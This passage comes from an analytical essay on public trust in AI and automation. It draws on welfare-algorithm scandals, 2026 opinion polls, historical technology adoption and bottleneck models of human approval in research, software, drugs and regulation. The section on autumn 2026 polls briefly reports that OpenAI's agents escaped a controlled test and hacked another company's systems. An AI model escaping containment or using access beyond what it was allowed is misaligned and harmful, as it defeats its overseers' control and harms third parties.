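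*Robodebt encore?* (Weisenberger, 2026) reported that parliament also passed changes to the national disability insurance scheme in August 2026. The bill allowed computers to make decisions that involve discretion or judgment. Its definition even included forming a state of mind, which judges in the 2018 tax case had said a decision requires a person to do. Australian politicians evidently remember Robodebt, since they bring it up in every such debate, but they still pass these laws.

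The Dutch childcare benefits scandal did more political damage. Over more than a decade, the tax authority wrongly accused over 20,000 parents of fraud, often because of small errors in their paperwork, and some had to repay tens of thousands of euros. A program that scored claims for risk counted not having Dutch nationality as a warning sign. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and the Dutch data protection authority later fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

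Two months after the government resigned, Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party again won the most seats, and the same four parties eventually formed the next coalition. The pandemic dominated that election, so it was hardly a vote on automation. The state did become more open about its programs. It launched a public register of government algorithms in 2022, and from 2023 a unit at the data protection authority coordinated their supervision.

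These scandals therefore changed the conditions for automation more than the amount of it, though nobody knows what either government would have automated otherwise. The reaction may have been weak partly because the harm reached people separately. Robodebt letters arrived one at a time over several years, and each recipient had to wonder whether she had made the mistake herself. Students graded by the British exam algorithm in 2020 got their results on the same morning, so they could compare them at once, and the government withdrew the grades within days.

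### The polls of autumn 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. In September, a researcher at Anthropic publicly resigned over the danger of human extinction, and heads of the leading companies called for slower development. In an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, 64% of Americans said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*.

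Americans were giving much the same answer before any of the incidents that might seem to explain the 64%. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives 63% for February, and YouGov (2026) found 71% in early May and 65% around the start of June. The October figure may even show slightly less concern. Pew let people answer that they weren't sure, and 16% did. Excluding them raises Pew's figure to 75%, which is the fairer comparison because almost everyone in the October poll chose one of the three answers.

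Pollsters who repeated their own questions found small changes in both directions. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 55% in March. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that the share who saw AI's impact on society as negative rose from 36% in August to 39% in September. The September poll had only 1,277 respondents, so the rise could easily be due to chance. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) reports that unfavourable views of AI fell from 51% in September to 45% in early October, despite a month of warnings from the industry's own leaders.

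The larger change came earlier and without any single incident. The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026) reports that Quinnipiac's figure rose 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026. By the summer, most people likely to be alarmed by AI may already have been alarmed. The incidents also happened inside computer systems that few people see, and they directly hurt hardly anyone.

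Events could still have changed what people fear. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, an October poll, found that 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems, compared with 65% for job losses. Nobody seems to have asked the same question a year earlier, so it's uncertain whether the incidents made hacking rank so high.

Most people who are worried want AI companies to slow down rather than stop for good. Quinnipiac found that 47% of Americans wanted companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. In mid-September, according to irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), between 45% and 51% of people in the United States, Canada and four European countries thought the development of more powerful AI should pause. These answers concern how fast companies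 build new systems, so someone could want a pause and still be happy for a ministry to sort its letters with an existing program.

### The cost of admitting it

People can't get used to a machine's good work if they don't know a machine did it, and those who use AI have a strong reason not to tell them. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which participants judged someone, such as a professor, analyst or manager, who did or didn't disclose using AI. Participants consistently trusted the person less after a disclosure, however it was worded and whether it was voluntary or compulsory. The loss of trust was smaller among participants who liked technology or thought it accurate, but it didn't disappear.

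Pew's survey is consistent with this. Kennedy (2025), in *From political speeches to songs, how would Americans react*, describes seven imagined cases like the candidate's speech, and reactions to all seven were more negative than positive.

Schilke and Reimann also found that people lose even more trust when somebody else exposes their use of AI than when they disclose it themselves. Whether a person keeps more trust by disclosing therefore depends on how likely she is to be caught. Suppose she loses an amount of trust D if she discloses and a larger amount E if she is exposed, and the chance of exposure is p. If she conceals her use of AI, she loses p × E on average, which is less than D whenever p is less than D ÷ E. When E is twice D, for example, she keeps more trust on average by staying silent unless the chance of exposure is above a half. The chance is probably much lower than that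 for a scientist who asked a chatbot to draft her discussion section.

If a journal requires every author to disclose AI use, and nearly all of them use AI, disclosing doesn't make one author look worse than another. The rule doesn't make readers judge AI use less harshly, and it works only if the journal can detect authors who break it.

Public agencies face a similar temptation. In October 2025 Australia's information commissioner reviewed 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions. IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* reports that four told the public they used automation, nine mentioned it without confirming that they used it, and ten didn't mention it. Some of the other 19 may not automate decisions at all, but outsiders can't tell which.

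This secrecy probably makes acceptance grow more slowly than the machines' record justifies. A program that correctly pays a million benefit claims attracts no attention. If it then underpays ten thousand people, journalists investigate, and many citizens first learn that the program exists. Almost all the automated decisions they know about are then failures.

### How America's parties changed places

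Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats for several years, but by 2026 they were less worried, as Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) shows. The table gives the share of each group who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Each party includes independents who lean towards it.

| Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
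|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 31% |
| 2022 | 38% | 45% | 31% |
| 2023 | 52% | 59% | 46% |
| 2024 | 51% | 55% | 46% |
| 2025 | 50% | 50% | 51% |
| 2026 | 52% | 49% | 56% |

The national figure has barely changed since 2023 because the two parties moved in opposite directions. Rutgers found the same pattern with a different question and type of sample. Between late 2024 and August 2026, the share of Democrats confident that AI would act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44%, while the Republican share rose from 45% to 56%.

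The change of president in January 2025 is a more likely cause of this than the machines' performance alone, because the machines improved equally for both parties. Donald Trump has backed fast AI development and appeared with the heads of AI companies, and voters often take their view of an unfamiliar subject from politicians they already like or dislike. Trust in federal information reversed in a similar way. According to AP-NORC (2026), between 2024 and 2026 the share who trusted it at least moderately rose from 26% to 49% among Republicans and fell from 72% to 41% among Democrats.

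Two details support this explanation. First, opinion changed most among people at the ideological ends, who tend to follow politics closely. Concern rose from 45% in 2023 to 63% in 2026 among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans, but it hardly changed among moderates in either party. Second, Navigator Research found that Republicans' net opinion of AI (the favourable share minus the unfavourable share) rose by 16 points in the month when Trump held a summit with AI executives.

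Democrats may also have become more pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs. The share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 58% in 2024 to 75% in 2026, while the Republican share hardly moved, from 70% to 68%. This explanation is hard to separate from the political one, because people who distrust a technology's political supporters will probably expect worse from the technology too.

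If party loyalty moved these numbers, another change of president could move them back, and neither party's current view would be a settled judgment about machines. The parties still agree about regulation. Rutgers found that 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans want strict rules for AI.

### Crops, reactors and lifts

Opinion polls about AI go back only a few years, so the history of older technologies is a useful supplement. Public opposition kept genetically modified (GM) crops out of most European fields and helped close Germany's nuclear power stations. Passengers came to accept lifts without operators, and few people now remember that anyone had doubts about them.

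The first large shipments of GM soya reached Europe from America in 1996. A few months earlier, the British government had admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from beef it had called safe, which made shoppers reluctant to believe that GM food was harmless. Supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their products, and from 1998 to 2004 the EU approved no new GM crops. European farmers now grow only one GM crop, an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain.

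Americans lost confidence as well. IPS Journal reports that 37% thought GM foods were safe in 2014 and 27% in 2020, while about 88% of scientists did. (The fall may be smaller than it looks, because the 2020 question let people answer that they didn't know enough.) Yet more than 90% of the maize and soya grown in the United States is genetically modified. Europe required labels from the late 1990s, so shoppers could refuse GM food. The United States had no compulsory national labels until 2022, and much of its GM maize goes to animals and fuel. Similar opinions had very different effects because only Europeans could easily avoid GM food.

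The German nuclear exit had causes that predate the Fukushima disaster of 2011, to which IPS Journal attributes it. Protesters occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl in 1975, and a law of 2002 already required Germany to close its reactors eventually. In 2010 Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' operating lives. It reversed that decision within months of Fukushima, and the last three reactors closed in April 2023. France kept its reactors after the same disaster. Fukushima had such a large effect in Germany because an anti-nuclear movement, a party and an earlier law were already in place. Opponents of AI had far less of this support when OpenAI's agents broke out of their test.

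Push-button lifts that passengers could operate themselves existed by the 1890s, but most large American office buildings still employed operators half a century later. In the usual account, passengers were afraid to ride alone, a 1945 strike by New York's operators showed building owners how much they depended on operators, and emergency telephones and stop buttons gradually reassured the public.

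Fear was only part of the reason lifts without operators were slow to spread. Early push-button lifts answered one call at a time, which was unworkable in a busy tower, and manufacturers began to sell controls that could coordinate several lifts without operators only around 1950. Operators then disappeared within a few decades. The case shows how easily a technical limit can be mistaken for a social one in hindsight.

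| | Lifts without operators | GM crops in Europe | Nuclear power in Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible benefit | A passenger gets to her floor | Mostly to farmers and seed companies | Electricity that is the same as any other |
| Choice | Stairs, or a stop button | Only where labels identify the food | None for people on the grid |
| Who bears the risk | Mainly the passenger | Shoppers and neighbouring farms | People near reactors and later generations |
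| Trust in the regulator | Inspectors already certified lifts | Low after the beef scandal | Weak since officials gave conflicting advice after Chernobyl |

Three cases can't show how much each factor matters, especially when all the differences between them would push acceptance in the same direction. Comparing uses of the same technology helps. Since 1982 people with diabetes have taken insulin made by genetically modified bacteria. Europeans accepted it with little fuss even while they rejected GM crops, so they can't have objected simply to genetic modification. A patient notices at once what insulin does for her, she and her doctor choose it, and she gets the benefit as well as the risk.

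Acceptance can also fade after a technology has become routine. IPS Journal notes that 64% of Americans called childhood vaccination extremely important in 2001, and 40% did in 2024. It attributes the drop to declining trust in institutions, which is plausible, but successful vaccines also make their benefit harder to notice, because parents no longer see the diseases.

A machine-designed drug has much in common with insulin. The patient can see whether it works and can refuse it, and a regulator that already tests drugs will have tested it. All four factors are unfavourable for a program that decides welfare claims. The government saves the money, the claimant can't take her claim elsewhere, she suffers if the program is wrong, and the state is supposed to regulate itself. Machine-drafted regulations are in some ways at an even greater disadvantage, because the people they bind may never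 learn that a machine was involved.

Governments could change trust in the regulator more directly than any other factor, and in the United States that trust is low. CBS News found in May 2026 that two-thirds of Americans doubted that government policy would ensure AI is used appropriately. IPS Journal argues that trust in government explains why people in countries such as South Korea and Sweden are more enthusiastic about AI. The OECD's figures support this for individuals but not for whole countries, so other factors must also contribute to the differences between countries.

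Australia's Royal Commission recommended a body to monitor and audit automated decisions in 2023, when the harm from Robodebt was still recent. In November 2026 the Centre for Public Integrity, an Australian research group, was still asking the government to set up an independent supervisor with the power to inspect the programs.

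## How withheld acceptance slows automation

Australia automated more even after the Robodebt scandal, so distrust of machines doesn't always slow automation. The size of any slowdown depends on how many tasks people keep from machines and how long those tasks take. Human approvals can take up a small share of the total time while machines are weak, but most of it once machines are strong enough to do the rest quickly.

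### From what machines can do to what they do

Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, models how rapid adoption of AI might damage the economy. The model includes a simple formula for how much work machines take over:

automated share = s × d

Here s is the share of tasks that AI is technically able to do, and d is the diffusion factor, the fraction of those tasks that firms hand over to it. With s at 0.60 and d at 0.80, AI does 48% of all tasks. Chen assumed the value of d and took s from the middle of a wide range, so the 48% is only illustrative.

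The diffusion factor doesn't isolate acceptance. Chen attributes the gap between d and 1 to the costs of checking AI's work, legal liability and fitting AI into a firm, and leaves public opinion out. Tasks that regulations reserve for people count against s, so a law that requires a doctor's signature looks like something AI is unable to do. It is clearer to leave such tasks in s and split the diffusion factor in two:

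automated share = s × a × u

Here a is the share of feasible tasks that the public, gatekeepers and the law allow machines to do, and u is the share of allowed tasks that organisations have handed over. If 60% of all tasks are feasible, a is 0.8 and u is 1, complete acceptance would raise the automated share from 48% to 60%. If a is 1 and u is 0.8 instead, the share would stay at 48% because everyone has already consented. Opinion polls can't supply a, because they cover only a handful of uses and a ministry or laboratory has thousands of tasks.

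Acceptance also affects timing. In Chen's model the diffusion factor follows an S-shaped curve:

d(t) = d_max ÷ (1 + e^(−κ(t − t₀)))

Adoption levels off at d_max, κ sets its speed, and t₀ is the year it reaches half of d_max. A permanent ban lowers d_max, a slow approval process makes t₀ later, and reluctant staff reduce κ. Suppose d_max is 0.8, κ is 0.5 a year and s stays at 0.6. Two years after t₀, machines do 35% of tasks. With a two-year approval delay, machines would do only 24% in that same year. The 11-point loss is temporary because both curves level off at 48%, whereas a permanent ban would lower that final level.

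### Amdahl's law

Automating more tasks won't finish a job much sooner if the slow tasks stay with people. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl made a similar point about programs in which some steps have to run one after another. His law applies to any job:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ k)

The share of the original time that machines speed up is p, and k is how many times faster they make it.

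A ten-month medical study might spend six months on design, analysis and writing, and four on approval by an ethics committee and review by a journal's referees. If machines did the first part 20 times faster, it would take 0.3 months, and the whole study would take 4.3 months, making it 2.3 times faster. Infinitely fast machines would save only another nine days, because the human approvals and review would still take four months. Shortening the approvals by one month would save more time than that.

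Four months is optimistic. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) cites average ethics approval times of 50 to 138 days, and a study in which peer review took 17 weeks. Funding takes even longer, at 12 to 18 months from submission to award for a biomedical grant, according to Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*. With a 12-month wait for a grant, automation would shorten the study from 22 months to 16.3, a speed-up of only 1.3 times.

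Hebenstreit and colleagues note that reviewers spend about six hours on a paper in each round, so for most of the 17 weeks nobody is reading it. A journal could remove much of the delay without replacing any of its human referees if it could get them to start at once. Blekhman describes a start-up, Capable, that says it can go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. It got its experimental protocols approved in advance and keeps veterinarians on standby, so people still approve the work but the experiments don't have to wait for them.

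*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) applies Amdahl's law to human judgment. In its model, people have to specify whatever the machine can't infer and check what it produces, so a task twice as large takes about twice as much human effort, however good the machine is. Liang acknowledges that this result follows from the model's assumptions, and one of them fails when software can do the checking. Checking the Riemann proof took minutes because mathematicians had already agreed to rely on proof checkers. Their acceptance had moved the checking from the human share of the work, 1 − p, to the machine's share, p.

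### Why stronger machines make approvals costlier

Hebenstreit and colleagues calculated how far AI could shorten a hypothetical 36-month biomedical project with 24 months of mental work and 12 months of laboratory work. Nobody can shorten three of the laboratory months, because cells and animals take time to grow. If machines make the rest of the work twice as fast, the project takes 19.5 months. If they make the mental work 100 times faster and the rest of the laboratory work 25 times faster, it takes 3.6 months.

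The calculation assumes complete acceptance, because it counts ethics approval and publication as mental work that machines speed up as much as any other. The last column below shows the result if four of the 24 months stay at human speed.

| How much machines speed up the work | Approvals speed up too | Four months of approvals stay human |
|---|---|---|
| Everything 2 times | 19.5 months | 21.5 months |
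| Mental work 100 times, laboratory work 25 times | 3.6 months | 7.6 months |

With the weaker machines, leaving approvals to humans adds two months to a project of more than a year and a half, but with the stronger ones it more than doubles the project's length. Human approval can therefore become the main cause of delay without getting any slower, because the rest of the work has sped up.

The larger speed-ups come from a few favourable cases, and real projects may never reach them. Hebenstreit and colleagues asked eight senior biomedical researchers about their estimates, and seven thought the team's estimated speed-up for running experiments was too high. If they are right, laboratory work will still take up much of the time and human approvals will matter less. But six of the eight also called the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools a major or crucial limit. Eight people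 are too few to settle either point.

### When review becomes a queue

The human part of the work can grow, although Amdahl's law treats it as fixed. If reviewers receive more work each month than they can handle, the backlog grows by the difference.

Suppose a journal's referees can handle 100 papers a month, and AI raises submissions from 100 to 130. The backlog grows by 30 papers a month and reaches 360 after a year. If the journal takes papers in order, a new one then waits an extra 3.6 months. AI saved 5.7 months on the ten-month study, but after 19 months the extra wait is just as long. The same team's next study then takes as long from start to publication as it did before AI, and the journal publishes no more papers than before.

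A journal can find more referees, limit submissions, review less carefully or let machines review. Software companies faced this choice early because AI could write code before it could do most other professional work.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told them to use AI to double the number of pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for approval) they completed. Ten months later, output per developer had roughly doubled. The company as a whole had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them.

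The company coped mainly by handing review to machines. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%. Human review also became more superficial, with the share of pull requests that reviewers commented on falling from about 39% to 21%.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much stricter rules would have limited the number of pull requests the company could handle. That number rose to 3.1 times its earlier level while the share receiving human comments fell from 39% to 21%, so about 1.7 times as many received human comments as before. If the company had insisted on the old rate and its reviewers had done no more work than they did, it could have handled only 1.7 times as many pull requests as before, a little over half of what it actually handled.

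He and colleagues found no sudden fall in quality. Developers didn't undo a larger share of changes than before, though this measure misses faults that nobody has noticed yet. The company let developers use AI without a spending limit, so the gains are probably larger than most firms would see.

Developers disagree about whether to give up human review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes one side that sees it as the bottleneck and another that wants people to stay accountable at every step. One company, StrongDM, instructs its AI agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans." A software firm can choose to drop its own human review, but a drug company can't opt out of review by a regulator.

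Faster coding has so far increased the output of finished software much less than one might expect. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. Those who adopted every generation of AI coding tools saved up to 180% more sets of code changes, but worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases, the finished versions that people can install.

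The researchers attribute the drop to AI's output being a poor substitute for human effort later in the process. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where 0 would mean that extra code is useless without a matching amount of human effort. In a simple one-stage model with this elasticity, where code and human effort start out equally important, unlimited code raises output by only 26%.

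It is unclear how much of this slowdown comes from withheld acceptance. Some teams require a person to approve each change, but people also have to decide what to build and whether it is ready, and AI may not yet make those decisions well. User demand is another limit. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in most of the marketplaces they examined, but no increase in overall use of new apps.

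### A new drug

*Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* gives the average length of each stage of drug development from 2011 to 2020. The right-hand column groups the stages by the main limit on each.

| Stage | Average length | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I: is it safe in a small group? | 2.3 years | Physical |
| Phase II: does it seem to work, and at what dose? | 3.6 years | Physical |
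| Phase III: does it work in a large trial? | 3.3 years | Physical |
| Regulatory process | 1.3 years | Social |
| Total | 10.5 years | |

More recent figures are similar. Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026) gives 8.9 years for 2024. IQVIA (2026), a company that runs clinical trials, puts the median for 2025 at 10 years, so development has recently become slower.

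If regulators fully trusted a machine to review drug applications and it decided instantly, the average drug would take 9.2 years to reach approval instead of 10.5, or about 12% less.

"Physical" is only an approximate label for the trials, because patients aren't taking the drug for all of those nine years. IQVIA (2025) found that gaps between trials typically add 17 months. Applied Clinical Trials attributes such gaps to companies' late decisions and poor preparation, which are neither physical limits nor refusals to accept a machine. Recruiting patients also took an average of 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9 in 2024.

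AI's largest reported savings in drug development come before clinical trials, where companies can use it without anyone's permission. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite one company that found a drug candidate for a lung disease in 18 months, a process that normally takes at least five or six years. But the industry as a whole hasn't become faster. *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) reports that 75% of AI-enabled drugs at small companies passed phase I, a far higher rate than for similar drugs developed without AI. The sample was small, and in phase II the AI-enabled drugs did no better than the others.

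The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has shown that people can review drugs much faster than they usually do. In June 2025 it announced vouchers that would cut its review from 10–12 months to one or two. By March 2026 it had approved four products with them, each within two months, according to BioSpace's *9 Months In, FDA’s New Priority Voucher Program Still Clouded With Uncertainty* (2026). Experts from across the agency reviewed each application as a team, instead of passing it from office to office. Three of the products were new doses, uses or combinations of drugs the FDA already knew, and the fourth was an old antibiotic, so they were probably easier to review than a new molecule. The FDA took four months to reject another drug.

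The faster reviews soon drew objections to their legitimacy. A member of Congress complained that the scheme was "shrouded in secrecy" and that political leaders were making the decisions. *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026) reports that the FDA has awarded no new vouchers since the commissioner who launched the scheme left in May. *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026) describes the pilot as quietly shelved, but the health department says it is continuing.

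Regulators can also shorten trials by accepting less evidence. BioSpace's *Boehringer Wins Speedy Lung Cancer Approval Under Commissioner’s Priority Program* (2026) reports that one of the four approvals was for a lung cancer drug. The FDA approved a wider use of the drug because tumours responded in an early trial, and the company still has to confirm that patients benefit. The length of a trial therefore depends partly on how much proof regulators choose to demand. If a program could one day reliably predict the result of a phase III trial, the same 3.3 years would become a social limit, because the regulator could choose to accept the prediction. No program can do that yet, so for now the requirement to run the trial adds little delay that AI could have prevented.

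### A US regulation

American law and White House rules set the length of several stages in making a regulation. The table shows these lengths for a major rule, which is one with large economic effects.

| Stage | Length | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Research, analysis and drafting | No fixed limit | Technical and social |
| White House review of the proposal | Up to 90 days, with extensions | Social |
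| Public comment | Usually at least 60 days | Social |
| Reading the comments and revising the text | No fixed limit | Technical and social |
| White House review of the final rule | Up to 90 days, with extensions | Social |
| Wait before the rule takes effect | At least 60 days | Social |

If the White House uses its full 90 days both times, the fixed stages add up to 300 days, or about ten months. Most slow regulations take much longer. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2012 that workplace safety standards issued between 1981 and 2010 had taken more than seven years on average.

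Suppose such a standard takes 84 months, ten of them in the fixed stages. If machines did everything else 20 times faster, the standard would take 13.7 months, about a sixth of the original time. The fixed stages would then account for nearly three-quarters of that time.

A real agency would save less, because much of those 74 months isn't work that a machine could do faster. The auditors blamed the long delays partly on changing priorities, the number of required procedures and the strength of evidence that courts demand. A model that drafts a rule in 20 minutes doesn't shorten the time the head of the agency takes to decide whether to pursue one. Workplace safety standards also take unusually long, so machines would save less time on the average regulation.

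Some of the fixed stages would also be needed even if everyone trusted machines. Businesses and citizens need time to read a proposal and object to it, whoever wrote it, and then to prepare for the new rule. If the White House let a program do both of its reviews in a day, 120 of the 300 days would remain. At most, the other 180 days could be delay caused by not accepting machines, and officials use some of that time to settle political disagreements between departments.

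### Two tests of which limit binds

Two thought experiments help identify what is slowing a particular kind of work. First, suppose that from today every gatekeeper treated a machine's work like that of an equally competent person. If the work would speed up a lot, a social limit is slowing it. Second, suppose that machines stopped improving today. If automation would soon stop too, a technical limit is slowing it. If automation would continue for years, machines can already do more than people have let them do or have started using them for.

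| Work | If acceptance were complete today | If machines stopped improving today |
|---|---|---|
| The ten-month study | It would take about two weeks, if machines also did the approvals and review 20 times faster | It would stay at 4.3 months until someone shortened the approvals |
| Code at the company He and colleagues studied | Little would change, because the company already accepts most machine work | Output might still rise as developers gained experience |
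| A new drug | It would reach patients about a year sooner | Trials would take as long as before, but more companies would use AI to find drugs |
| A major US regulation | The White House reviews could shrink by up to six months | Agencies would go on adopting tools for drafting and for sorting comments |

The software company is the closest real example of the first test. Its managers wanted developers to use AI, paid for as much as they needed and let programs approve some of the code. Yet using AI raised developers' output by about 44% in newer collections of code and only 12% in older ones, and the 12% could be due to chance. Since the same management encouraged AI everywhere, withheld acceptance probably doesn't explain the difference. The tools may work less well on old code, or old code may be harder for anyone to change.

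The company provides weaker evidence on the second test. Developers' gains grew from about 1.5 times after three months of using AI to 2 times after nine. Practice with the tools may explain the increase, but the AI models also improved during those months, and He and colleagues couldn't separate the two effects.

The tests can also give separate savings that don't add up to the combined saving. In the 36-month example, if machines double the speed of most work and four months of approvals stay human, the project takes 21.5 months. Complete acceptance alone would then save two months, stronger machines alone about 14, and both together about 18. The extra two months depend on both changes, so they can't be attributed to either limit alone.

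Both tests also leave out the consequences of mistakes. The first assumes that gatekeepers accept only work as good as a competent person's, but they may have no quick way to tell whether work meets that standard. Robodebt saved officials the time of checking each debt, but the Australian government later had to deal with hundreds of thousands of unlawful debts.

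## Whether social or technical limits now set the pace

Calculations about one drug or one regulation do not show what is holding automation back in general. Forecasters disagree mostly about whether better machines can overcome the obstacles that people and institutions create. Some expect those obstacles to remain however much the machines improve, while others expect them to weaken once people lose too much by refusing a machine. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, thinks they will stay strong at first and then weaken.

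### The case for institutions

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the fullest case that institutions set the pace in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They argue that new AI methods have to be turned into products, people and firms have to adopt those products, and industries then have to reorganise around them. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a breakthrough in methods may not speed up the later ones. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, even if its abilities improve quickly.

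Their best evidence comes from decisions about people. They collected about 50 uses of machine learning to predict how individuals will behave, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods, and none used the kind of model behind chatbots. A major reason is that complex models are hard to test. The health software company Epic sold a tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that had looked accurate in testing. But one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis. In hospitals the tool missed two-thirds of cases, so a hospital would have been right to refuse it, even if that meant adopting AI more slowly.

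Some knowledge can also be gained only by experimenting on people, as in drug trials or economic policy. Narayanan and Kapoor think societies probably won't let AI developers rapidly increase the number of such experiments, and shouldn't. In a later guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they extend the argument to machines that improve themselves, because a system's ability to redesign its own software doesn't by itself reform a government agency. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-20th-century technology, although the drawbacks are widely recognized. They concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems do learn to improve themselves.

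The figures on use are evidence that AI has spread slowly, but they show little about whether people refused it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on a given day. Both figures are old, and nobody had forbidden these people to use the tools more.

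Channing and Ghosh's claim that the main barriers to AI in science are social has the same problem. They mean that scientists get little career reward for sharing data, store it in incompatible formats and have unequal access to computers. In one project, reconciling just nine files from a cancer imaging archive took 329.5 hours over six months. A language model could probably do much of that work today. If so, better technology would remove an obstacle that Channing and Ghosh trace to institutions, even if no gatekeeper changed its position.

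### The case for capability

In 2023 Tom Davidson modelled a very different future for Open Philanthropy, an American funder. His model, as Sarma and colleagues describe it, tracks how quickly AI can replace human researchers as hardware gets cheaper and training more efficient. Each gain in automation speeds up research, which brings the next gain sooner. In the model, under a wide range of assumptions, AI goes from slightly speeding up research to being able to replace researchers in only a few years.

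A simpler example shows why the process accelerates. Suppose AI research consists of ten equally long tasks, and people working without AI would need a year to find out how to automate each one. Suppose that a task takes no time once it is automated. The first task then takes a year to automate, the second 0.9 years, the third 0.8, and the last 0.1. The first five take four years and the last five take 18 months, so automating all ten takes 5.5 years instead of 10.

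If people insist on keeping two of the ten tasks, research can never go more than five times its original speed. So even this argument depends on how much work people are willing to hand over, at least where they keep tasks by choice. Sarma and colleagues point out that the results of Davidson's model depend largely on the speed and ceiling of automation, which are both very uncertain, and that nobody has systematically replicated the model or tried to find where it fails.

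Davidson's argument is about research, but others argue that the use of AI would spread just as fast. Factories took decades to benefit from electricity because people had to redesign them. A capable enough AI system could do the redesigning itself, by learning on the job how a firm works and solving the problems that arise during installation. Firms and countries that resisted AI would fall behind and have to adopt it.

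This argument is hard to test because it concerns machines far more capable than today's. If productivity stays flat, its supporters can say the machines aren't good enough yet. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, criticise writers who expect advanced AI to dissolve human institutions and leave only progress. The argument is stronger for some obstacles than for others. A system that learned a ministry's procedures perfectly could save months of reorganisation, but it still wouldn't have the authority to sign a regulation.

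### Amodei's view

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei mainly asks how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon. Even a large population of AI systems more capable than Nobel laureates would have to wait for cells to grow and factories to be built, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. He still expects such systems to achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten years.

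Amodei includes human obstacles among the limits. *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a LessWrong discussion of his essay, quotes his examples: legal requirements for clinical trials, people's habits and the behaviour of governments. He thinks a well-behaved AI would respect these even when they are inefficient, but he expects intelligent systems to find legitimate ways around many of them over time.

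Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow partly because most new drugs barely work. By a common rule of thumb, a trial comparing a drug with a placebo needs about 16 ÷ d² patients in each group, where d is the drug's effect in standard deviations. A drug with a small effect of 0.2 needs 400 patients per group, and one with a large effect of 0.8 needs 25. If AI designed drugs that worked much better, companies could recruit for these trials faster without regulators relaxing their standard of proof. But regulators also want to know about rare side effects, and finding those takes many patients however well the drug works.

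Critics have challenged this view from both sides. *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, agrees with much of the essay but expects slower progress, because its author thinks human failings and laws are stronger constraints. In the LessWrong discussion, a commenter complained that Amodei seems to assume, without argument, that machines will stay only a little smarter than the best humans for five to ten years. The commenter thought that if Amodei expects people to slow AI down on purpose, he should say so. Amodei answers in a footnote that AI will probably help to build better AI, but that the effect will be smaller than people imagine because additional intelligence brings diminishing returns.

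If institutions set the pace of automation, better machines should change little while the rules stay the same. If capability sets the pace, the same improvements should still spread quickly, and the rules should follow. The evidence differs a good deal between fields.

### Open-ended research

When AI is used less than its test scores would suggest, the reason might be only that the tests were unlike the job, rather than that people resist using it. Kapoor, Hall and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that benchmarks can overstate or understate what AI can do in practice, because they favour tasks that are easy to specify and mark automatically, and run on small budgets.

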